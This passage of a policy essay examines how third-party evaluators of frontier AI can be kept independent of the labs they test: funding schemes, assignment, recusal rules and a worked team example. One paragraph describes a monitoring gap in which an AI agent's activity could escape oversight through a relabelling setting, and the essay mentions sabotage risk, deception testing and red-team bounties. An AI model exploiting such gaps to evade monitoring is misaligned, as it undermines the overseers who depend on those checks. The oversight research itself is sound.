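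For the most capable general-purpose models, labs can follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must promise to protect commercial secrets. An evaluator could meet all these criteria while owning shares in the lab. Whether it would still count as "independent" depends on how regulators interpret the word.

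A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is close to the rule of necessity for judges, except that the signatory declares the necessity.

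The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, a power that no American law in the table provides. The Commission may do this only for particular investigations, when the information from a lab is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

### The White House accord

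On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
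3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

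Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business.

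The accord's wording, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), supports Desai's criticism, whatever she stands to gain from it. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to carry out "independent assessments". The accord also calls the board committee independent, but never defines the word. Desai's interest matters more when she proposes solutions. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent quality reviews. These would all help, but the lab would still choose and pay its assessor, which is how firms like hers make their money.

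On 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed dates with the companies. Each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "independent" no longer appears. That may only be loose drafting, but the accord does not define the word anyway, so Anthropic could presumably name Accenture as its auditor.

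The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies do not need minimum standards for their internal controls until 31 January 2027, so each may hire an auditor a month before settling what the auditor will check. The independent directors aim to meet by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

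The accord's board committee oversees the external auditor but, unlike the audit committee of a listed American company, has no express power to appoint one. The companies could improve the accord without any new law by giving the committee that power when it first meets. This would protect the auditor from managers who want to release a model, but it would do much less for the public because directors still owe their loyalty to the company.

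### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies keep paying for evaluation but no longer choose their evaluators.

1. **A compulsory levy.** A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, including the number of model families, major changes to them and the complexity of the tests, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. A company cannot withhold it after a bad report, as with the levy that funds the American inspectors of auditors.
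2. **A list of qualified evaluators.** An oversight body decides who is competent for which type of work and reviews a sample of what they produce. It does no evaluations of its own.
3. **Bids.** A separately governed fund administrator invites bids for each job. Evaluators submit a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they will need.
4. **Assignment.** A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules first rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure. It compares prices only among those that remain. If several evaluators qualify, it uses rotation or competitive selection in a way that does not favour those who already have the work.
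5. **Objections.** The company can challenge the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing skill. It cannot propose a replacement it prefers.
6. **Payment by milestone.** The evaluator is entitled to payment when it finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect and submits its final assessment. The result does not affect the amount.

Under the last rule, an evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A bonus for each failure would give evaluators the same motive as the Ohio mayor who was paid for each conviction.

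Suppose a lab is about to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Today, it could invite a group it knows, agree on two weeks of testing and read the draft report. Under the scheme, the lab would already have paid its fee. Three groups might bid, and the committee might reject one for poor security and choose between the other two by rotation. If the lab refused to hand over a version without safeguards, an arbitrator could order it to. If the evidence never arrived, the evaluator could report that it was insufficient, and the lab could not treat that finding as a pass.

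Evaluators would then need to please the fund instead of one lab. The proposal deals with this by letting past quality reviews influence future assignments. For that to work, the reviewers must be able to recognise good work, which is difficult in a field without settled methods. The Gujarat experiment supports the proposal's protected reserve for repeat tests, because its success may have depended on unannounced re-checks as well as on assignment.

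The evaluator's pay would depend partly on whether it followed its approved plan, but the proposal needs more detail on who would check this. Someone would have to read the work, and the proposal would keep findings from the fund administrator because seeing them might affect its impartiality. The oversight body receives the full report, so it could certify each milestone without telling the administrator what the evaluator found.

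Kalkar and her co-author Rumman Chowdhury are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and might bid for work from such a fund. They also want evaluation to extend from labs to the many businesses that use AI, which would enlarge the market for it. Their interest resembles Desai's, but their scheme would stop evaluators from winning work by pleasing the client.

### A voluntary fund

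Labs could set up a pooled fund without a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading labs each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The labs' Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding.

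Top companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million a year, comparable to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Even if six labs each paid the maximum, the fund would have only $300 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in evaluation capacity, so the fund could lose its best staff to the arrangement it was supposed to replace.

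The bigger problem is that a lab can stop contributing. Meta tried to solve this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about content the company removes from its platforms. It put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. This protects current members well, but the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time. An evaluator paid from a similar trust could report freely at first but might become more cautious as the balance ran down.

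The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees choose and review its research, independently of both funders. If one lab withdrew, an equivalent for AI would survive more easily than a fund that depended on labs alone.

### Reviews ordered by a regulator

British financial regulation has a simpler way of separating who chooses the reviewer from who pays. If the Financial Conduct Authority is worried about a bank or insurer, it can order a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The authority either appoints the expert itself or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays in both cases.

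A review that the regulator orders and the company pays for needs no central fund, and the regulator can start with a single case. The expert still takes the company's money, but knows that the regulator ordered the work and will read the result. Such reviews would suit urgent problems, such as a model that had broken out of its test environment. They are less suitable for routine testing before release, because a regulator has to suspect something before it can order one. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea for disputed findings and extra assessments, and note that a law would have to define when a regulator could order a review. The United States would first need a regulator with legal power over labs.

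A government could also do the testing itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Government testing would remove the fee altogether, but its quality would depend on whether the government wanted strict evaluation and could pay enough to recruit people whom labs also want.

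### Objections to a pooled fund

A single fund could be captured, and the consequences would be worse than when one lab influences one evaluator. At present, a group that loses work from OpenAI may still work with Anthropic or rely on donations. If one administrator controlled most of the paid work, a group that displeased it might have to close. Labs would lobby over the size of the levy and the choice of administrator. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their products since 1992. They do not choose their reviewers, but the regulator negotiates review deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the arrangement every five years.

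The people who assign the work may have conflicts too. Anyone qualified to judge a plan for testing deceptive behaviour has probably worked at a lab, at an evaluator or with people from both. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that shared social circles and similar beliefs about risk could produce a "monoculture". Keeping companies and evaluators off the committee would exclude their current employees, but friends of those employees could still serve. A committee that included people from insurance, public health or other safety-critical fields would have fewer such ties but would need more technical advice.

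Cost is a serious objection while the industry is small. The full scheme requires an oversight body, a fund administrator, bodies to certify individual evaluators, institutions to validate test methods and an arbitrator. Most of these do not exist for AI. With perhaps half a dozen frontier labs, running the system could cost more than the tests. A legislature could begin with the levy and the assignment committee and add the other parts once there was enough work to justify them.

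Selecting an evaluator separately for each release could delay the results until they are no longer useful. If bidding took three weeks, selection two and objections one, a four-week test would finish ten weeks after the administrator announced the job. With about two months between releases, the lab might already have replaced the model. The administrator could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a lab for a fixed term, such as two years, to test every major release. The lab could not dismiss the evaluator, much as a judge in Canada can have secure tenure for a single task. But the evaluator could become friends with the lab's staff over two years, so the administrator would have to weigh speed against familiarity when setting the term.

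Random assignment is also difficult because AI evaluators have different skills. A lottery among all qualified groups could assign a biologist to test for deception. A lottery limited to specialists might include only one or two groups, and the lab would know in advance which was likely to be chosen. Kalkar and colleagues propose choosing by competence first and letting groups form a consortium if none has all the skills. That is sensible, but the more weight the committee gives to skill, the easier its choice is to predict, and a lab that can predict its evaluator can do it favors beforehand. The fund would need to train new groups before rotation could help much.

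### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States has already passed a law intended to stop companies from choosing their own assessors, but never carried it out. After the financial crisis, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that banks no longer choose which agency gave the first rating to structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of mortgages and other loans. Instead, a board supervised by the SEC, with a majority of investors, would assign an agency to each new security. The issuer would still pay for the rating and could buy additional ones from any agency. The Senate adopted the proposal 64 to 35 in May 2010.

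House and Senate negotiators replaced the Senate provision with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC to study the problem for up to two years and then set up an assignment system, but only as it considered "necessary or appropriate". The SEC was to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC has never adopted an assignment system, and issuers still choose who rates them.

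Critics of the plan argued that agencies would stop competing to be accurate if work came to them automatically. This objection has little force for AI evaluators, who now have more reason to compete to please labs than to be accurate. Critics also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as official. That could happen with AI, since a lab would surely advertise that a government-backed fund had chosen its evaluator. So the public statement for each test would have to specify the model version, what the evaluator tested and what it could not see.

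A harder problem for the SEC was how to reward agencies for good ratings, because it can take years to learn which borrowers will default. A danger that an AI evaluator misses may never materialise, so a fund would have to rely on its repeat tests instead of evaluators' track records.

Congress approved the idea of assignment in Section 939F, but the SEC let it drop, even though inflated ratings had recently helped to cause a crisis. Assignment was never tried, so its failure to take effect is not evidence that it wouldn't work. The SEC had about ten registered agencies to assign and decades of experience in supervising markets. An AI fund would start with fewer evaluators and, in the United States, no established regulator. If a bill merely authorised an agency to create such a fund, the agency might well let the idea drop too. Illinois took a firmer approach and wrote a start date for its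 audits into the statute. A bill could also set a fixed date for a levy and an assignment rule to take effect.

The SEC also had a cheaper alternative in place. Its Rule 17g-5 requires a bank that hires one agency to rate a structured product to give other agencies the same information, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. Few did, because no one paid them for the work. Similarly, labs could open their models to any qualified evaluator and still get very few second opinions unless someone paid for them.

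## Which rules suit which ties between evaluators and labs

AI evaluators resemble judges, auditors, arbitrators and expert witnesses in different ways, so no single profession's conflict rules suit them completely. How strict a rule should be depends largely on how much power a finding carries and how easily someone can correct it.

| Question | Judge | Auditor of a listed company | Arbitrator | One side's expert witness | AI evaluator |
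|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the finding bind anyone? | Yes | No, but the company needs an audit opinion | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Who chose the assessor? | The court system | The company's audit committee | Both sides, or a court | The side that pays | Usually the lab |
| Who can withdraw access? | Neither side | The company, if it can do without a clean opinion | Neither side alone | The client | The lab |
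| Who can check the work? | A higher court | Inspectors from the audit regulator | Courts, on narrow grounds | The other side's expert | Often nobody outside the lab |
| How many qualified substitutes are there? | Usually many | Few for the largest companies | Few in some trades | Usually several | Very few |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by labs or by vendors that labs select. That overlooks the government institutes, but it is true of most testing. An evaluator selected by a lab is most like an expert whom one side hires for a lawsuit. A biased expert does limited damage in court, because the other side can cross-examine them and call its own expert, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. When a lab hires an evaluator, there is no opposing side to challenge the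 findings. The public relies on the report much as investors rely on an audit, but no regulator inspects the evaluator's work.

Justice Black argued that arbitrators should face strict disclosure rules because nobody can appeal their mistakes. For evaluators, this seems weightier than the argument for treating them more leniently than judges, which is that their findings rarely bind anyone. A lab may release a model partly because of a favourable report, even though the report does not oblige it to.

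Some evaluation work is much easier to check than the rest. In notes on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. A security tester who breaks into a system generates a fact, and the lab can confirm it by repeating the attack. METR was analysing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and readers had to trust METR's judgement of material they could not see. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills differ. Separating them would also make conflicts of interest less harmful, because an evaluator with a friend at the lab could supply an attack that others can reproduce, while someone else judges the private evidence.

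However, some of the facts that evaluators generate are hard to check. Evaluators often keep their test questions secret, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the questions were poor.

### The shortage of evaluators

Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the labs, according to a 2026 opinion article in Fortune that supports the federal bill to license evaluators. Working at a lab is therefore one of the main ways to become a good evaluator, and a rule barring former employees would exclude many of the people best able to do the job.

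The evaluation groups also share people. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman. If a conflict at METR involved him, Transluce would not be a fully independent substitute.

Embedded evaluation will make the shortage worse. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuously assessing at least three areas at each lab: how it monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. They note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Two evaluators for each area at six labs would be 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff. If evaluators worked at a lab for a year and then had to wait a year before moving to a rival, the field would need 72.

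Several measures could enlarge the pool of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia for groups that lack some of the expertise they need. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop tests on openly available models and then transfer them to closed ones, which would let newcomers learn the work before any lab gave them access.

The shortage is a good reason to remove one person from one test instead of barring a whole organisation. It does little to justify tolerating a tie that someone could end without losing any expertise, such as a red-teamer's shares in a lab, which they could sell.

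### Bans, disclosure, public testing or better access

Some researchers want rules like those for financial auditors, which forbid certain ties outright. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 13 audit schemes in fields from children's products to nursing homes and reviewed research on what makes audits reliable. One study found that vehicle testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. Another, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

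Raji and colleagues conclude that companies ideally should not choose or directly pay their auditors. If the company also decides what the auditor may see, and little happens after the report, they think the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning a company's audit of itself. They cite HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools that commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope and handled the publicity about the results.

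The evidence is stronger for some bans than for others. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which the hope of selling other services did not lower the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover. Another study found few benefits from rotating audit partners, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a change. Bans work best when someone checks the replacement's competence. In the survey, every outside audit scheme that let the company choose and pay its auditor required the auditor to be accredited. AI evaluation has no established equivalent, so a ban could replace an expert who has a conflict of interest with an independent evaluator who lacks the necessary expertise.

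Charnock and colleagues prefer that conflicts be disclosed and handled case by case. They call a blanket exclusion of people with past connections to a lab impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. They also discuss rotating evaluators so that nobody becomes too close to a lab's staff. If a group is too small to rotate, they suggest that colleagues who do not work inside the lab periodically review the findings.

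That approach suits a conflict that belongs to one person. It does much less to address a conflict that comes from an organisation's income, because the colleagues who review the findings depend on the same lab for their salaries. The disclosure experiments are another reason for caution, because readers often failed to discount biased advice enough.

A third group of proposals would give the most important tests to public bodies. Stein and colleagues found that American public bodies do more of the auditing when the potential harm to outsiders is high, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. They are heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private firms test most radio devices. Stein and colleagues would accept an auditor chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the test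 is standardised, and neither is true of tests for deception in AI models.

They also point out that the hope of being rehired can give an auditor a reason to be lenient if the company makes that decision, or to do good work if a public body does. However, their study describes who performs audits in nine industries and does not measure which arrangement produces better audits.

Government evaluators have interests too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is worried about models secretly trained to serve a particular person or group. It notes that only executive-branch agencies are positioned to look for such loyalties in models the government uses, and that the executive branch has enormous leverage over the labs. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the federal framework for testing models before release keeps its criteria and its "trusted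 partners" secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check those partners for conflicts. A government institute that took no money from labs would still need to publish its staff's ties and protect its staff from political pressure.

The last position is that access and competence matter more than formal independence. For example, METR's first embedded test at Anthropic found a flaw in the company's monitoring. Anthropic monitored only activity that its systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing one setting altered the label, so an AI agent's activity could escape monitoring entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator with no ties to Anthropic and no access to its systems would probably have missed it.

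Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control without deeper access. Apollo makes its money from evaluation and benefits from deeper access, but METR's example independently supports the argument. Competence is also a constraint. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

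Evaluators who have access can still examine the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Evaluators also become dependent on a lab if it can withdraw their access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure they needed had at most partial independence.

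Suppose a model has ten serious flaws. An evaluator with no ties and little access finds three and reports them all. An embedded evaluator finds eight, but plays down two out of loyalty to the lab. The embedded evaluator still reports twice as many flaws, so the lab can fix more of them. But the two it played down may be the ones that should have stopped the release. Access therefore matters more than independence when the purpose is to find and fix flaws, but less when the purpose is to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

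### Shares, job talks and advice to the lab

The American rule that disqualifies judges who have any financial interest in a party, however small, suits equity well. For evaluators, it should also cover shares in rival labs, which might rise in value after a damaging report on the lab being evaluated. The rule is harder to apply when a lab's shares don't trade publicly, because a former employee may be unable to sell them. That person should work on other labs' models until they can sell.

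An evaluator who is discussing a job with a lab should stop working on that lab's evaluation when the talks begin. A cooling-off period would extend this protection. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. In AI, a year could cover about six model releases, which is long enough for the lab's interest in rewarding a particular report to fade. But the wait would be a heavy burden on a junior evaluator whose other possible employers are mostly labs.

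Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before an evaluator joins either the lab they assessed or one of its competitors. Labs have a reason to accept a waiting period before moves to competitors, because it protects their secrets. They have less reason to give up hiring the evaluator themselves, although that is the move most likely to influence a report. An evaluation group could ask the lab to promise not to recruit the group's staff during the work or for a set time afterwards, which would put the duty on the party making the offer. Evaluators could still hope for a job after that period ended.

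The auditors' ban on checking one's own work best suits an evaluator who has advised a lab on the safeguard under test. The ban should continue for later versions that keep the same basic design, since a failure would still reflect badly on the adviser. It is harder to apply when testing naturally leads to advice. For example, METR found bugs in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. An evaluator can safely explain what went wrong and what a repair must achieve. If they also design the repair, someone else should test it.

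### Fees, credits and donors

A complete ban on fees would leave many evaluators without enough money to operate, so the accountants' limits on dependence are more useful. Their 15% threshold is too low for a field with so few labs, but a higher threshold could trigger two of the same requirements, public disclosure of the dependence and an outside review before publication. A ban on selling the lab other services would be easier to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants this ban for embedded evaluators, and the emissions study supports it.

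Free computing credits are harder to classify. If an evaluator uses a lab's credits only to test that lab's models, the credits resemble the records a company must show its auditor, and nobody gets richer. If the evaluator also uses them for its own research or software, they save it money and should count as income. The credits are hard to price because a lab's list price may be far above what the computing costs the lab. An evaluator could publish the number of tokens it used and what it used them for, so that readers can calculate their value at either list price or cost. A lab can also make its credits safer by committing to provide them for a fixed period.

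Neither section 455 nor AEF-1's checklist deals properly with donors who own shares in a lab. *Ward v. Monroeville*, a case about a village that depended on revenue from traffic fines, is more useful because it concerned an institution's budget. A donor's share of the evaluator's budget matters, and so does the share of the donor's wealth that is in the lab. A donor who supplies 30% of the budget is a serious concern if half their wealth is in the lab, but much less of one if their holding is tiny.

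An evaluator could ask every large donor for an approximate range for the value of its AI investments and report any donor that refuses to answer. Turning down money from every investor in AI would be safer, but the evaluator might then have to replace those grants with fees from a lab.

### Friendship and dependence on access

Friendships have to be judged case by case, and the courts' informed observer test allows for that. Australia's requirement to explain how a tie could distort the decision is a useful addition. For example, an evaluator whose old classmate works in a lab's sales team has little reason to misjudge a safeguard, but an evaluator who lives with the engineer who built it should not be testing it.

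It is hard to find an observer who knows the facts. An outside reviewer like the one Gyges proposed for METR could fill that role and also decide who may work on each test. Audit firms offer a partial model, since they must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards. AI evaluators and lab staff share a small social world, so the outside reviewer would have to concentrate on close ties to avoid excluding nearly everyone.

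Recusal doesn't help when an evaluator depends on a lab's permission for access, so rules like those that protect judges' tenure fit better. A contract could guarantee access for a whole test or a fixed term and let the lab end it early only for a specific breach, such as leaking secrets. An outside arbitrator could decide any dispute. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs also give evaluators reasons when they refuse a request for information.

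An exit clause would undo much of this protection by letting a lab block publication of the findings. The public would learn only that an assessment took place, its purpose and its dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but it would also give the evaluator a reason to soften a report to get it published. Charnock and colleagues discuss this option but recommend guarantees that labs cannot block publication.

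An evaluator can also protect itself by having other work. Buck writes that Redwood could survive if labs refused to deal with it officially, because it does not depend much on official relationships with them. This gives it an advantage over a group that only tests unreleased models.

When a lab refuses access, the evaluator has to decide what to conclude. According to Buck, assuming the worst gives labs a reason to cooperate, but a lab can then discredit the evaluator by telling better-informed people that the rating is obviously wrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored labs on safety, gave Google a low security rating for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind staff found its scores less credible as a result. An evaluator could instead decline to give an opinion, as auditors do, but this puts pressure on a lab only if somebody requires an opinion before release.

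No contract can make a lab invite the same evaluator back. A law or an independent body would have to take that choice away from the lab.

### Red-teamers paid for each flaw

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for each security flaw they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a workshop report, lists them among the incentives that software security has and general-purpose AI still lacked. A red-teamer paid this way earns nothing for reporting that a model is safe, so the concern is that they will be too harsh rather than, as usual, too lenient.

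The mayor in *Tumey* had a similar incentive, but he decided the case. A bounty hunter only makes an accusation, and the lab can test it by repeating the attack. Exaggeration is therefore less dangerous than in a courtroom, but it can still waste engineers' time and make a model look worse than its competitors.

Payment per flaw also affects which flaws people look for. Suppose the lab pays $500 for any flaw and $10,000 for a serious one. In a week, a red-teamer could find ten slight variations on a known trick and earn $5,000, or work on a difficult attack with a 20% chance of success, which is worth $2,000 on average. The variations pay better, although the difficult attack would be more useful. If the lab paid once for each underlying cause, the variations would earn only $500 and the difficult attack would pay better.

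Someone then has to decide what counts as one cause. Rumman Chowdhury told the Stanford workshop that AI systems are probabilistic and that their negative effects are hard to identify precisely. An attack might work once in fifty attempts, or produce an answer that only a biologist would recognise as dangerous. If the lab makes these decisions, it can save money and embarrassment by calling a serious flaw minor. A red-teamer who wants to keep earning may stop arguing, which brings back some of the ordinary pressure to please the lab. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for disclosing flaws with an adjudication process. An adjudicator whom the lab did not choose would suit bounties well.

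The bans on contingent pay for auditors and embedded evaluators would forbid bounties if applied literally to all red-teaming. That would go too far, because bounties are a cheap way to collect reproducible attacks from people who might otherwise have no reason to look for them. The ban makes sense for anyone who judges the model's overall safety. A person with unpaid bounty claims should not write that assessment, and a lab should not present a shortage of claims as evidence of safety, since people may have found the bounties too small.

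### One team under four rules

Suppose five people run a small evaluation group that earns $2 million a year. One lab pays $800,000 of this, or 40%, and can choose another evaluator next year. The lab has asked the group to spend two weeks attacking a safeguard meant to stop AI from helping with biological weapons.

Ana directs the group and raises its money. Ben worked on a different safeguard at the lab until 14 months ago and has sold all his shares. The lab began work on the new safeguard after he left. Chloe's husband owns $20,000 of the lab's shares. The other two have no personal ties to the lab.

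Under section 455, Chloe would have to withdraw because of her husband's shares. Ben's old job is not on the list of disqualifying ties, but he would have to withdraw if he had personal knowledge of facts in dispute, perhaps because the new safeguard reused his earlier work. The income from the lab is a bigger problem. If spending is spread evenly, losing the lab would remove the money for two of the five jobs. A judge whose job depended so heavily on keeping one party satisfied would almost certainly have to withdraw, and all five staff are in that position. Under the rule of necessity, they could still run the test only if nobody without such a stake were able to do it.

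The SEC rule would allow the fee in principle, since it is written for auditors who are paid by their clients. It sets no maximum share of income, though a reasonable investor might still doubt an auditor that depended on one client for 40% of its income. Ben could take part because he would not be assessing work from his time as an employee. Chloe's husband's shares would compromise the whole group's independence while she remained on the team. Removing her from the team would solve the problem if she were an ordinary employee. If she were a partner in the same office as Ana, the rule would still cover her, and her husband would have to sell his shares.

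An English court would probably keep Ben unless the two safeguards were closely related. For Chloe, it would consider whether the test could realistically affect the share price, so a $20,000 holding in a very large company might not be decisive. It would probably treat Ana's group's 40% dependence on the lab as decisive. In *Cofely v Bingham* (2016), the High Court found a real possibility of bias in an arbitrator with a smaller dependence, who had earned about a quarter of his income over three years from cases involving one party. His defensive response to questions about it also counted against him.

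AEF-1 would let all five work on the test, provided the lab did not control the group and the group disclosed its relevant conflicts. Ben could truthfully answer that he does not currently work for the lab. The general duty to disclose should cover the husband's shares, but someone who answered only the numbered questions might leave them out because of the gap Bak-Coleman found on family ties.

| Tie | Section 455 | SEC rule | English test | AEF-1 |
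|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's former job | Allowed, unless he knows disputed facts or raises reasonable doubt | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed; the checklist asks only about current jobs |
| Chloe's husband's shares | She must withdraw | He must sell, or she must leave the team if that is enough | Depends on whether the test could affect their value | Allowed if disclosed |
| 40% of income | Probably disqualifies everyone | No fixed limit, but the general test may still disqualify the group | Probably disqualifies the group | Allowed without control by the lab |
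| Who can do the test | Probably nobody, unless necessity applies | Four or five people, if the income passes the general test | Probably nobody | All five |

The rules differ most over income from the lab, which is also the hardest tie to change. To bring the lab's $800,000 below 15% of its total income, the group would have to raise its other funding from $1.2 million to over $4.5 million. Alternatively, it could cut its work for the lab to about $210,000 a year and lose nearly $600,000.

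The personal ties would be much easier to deal with. Five people working for two weeks provide 50 working days. If the group removed Ben and Chloe, the other three could do the same amount of work in a little over three weeks. Ben could write down what he knows about the lab's systems before the test began, so the group would keep some of his expertise. If Chloe's husband sold his shares first, she could take part, and the four evaluators would need two and a half weeks.

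That would not address the $800,000. For this test, the lab could pay the full fee in advance and give up its right to end the work early. An evaluator with no income from the lab could also review the evidence before publication. Even with both safeguards, Ana would still have to ask the lab for next year's contract.
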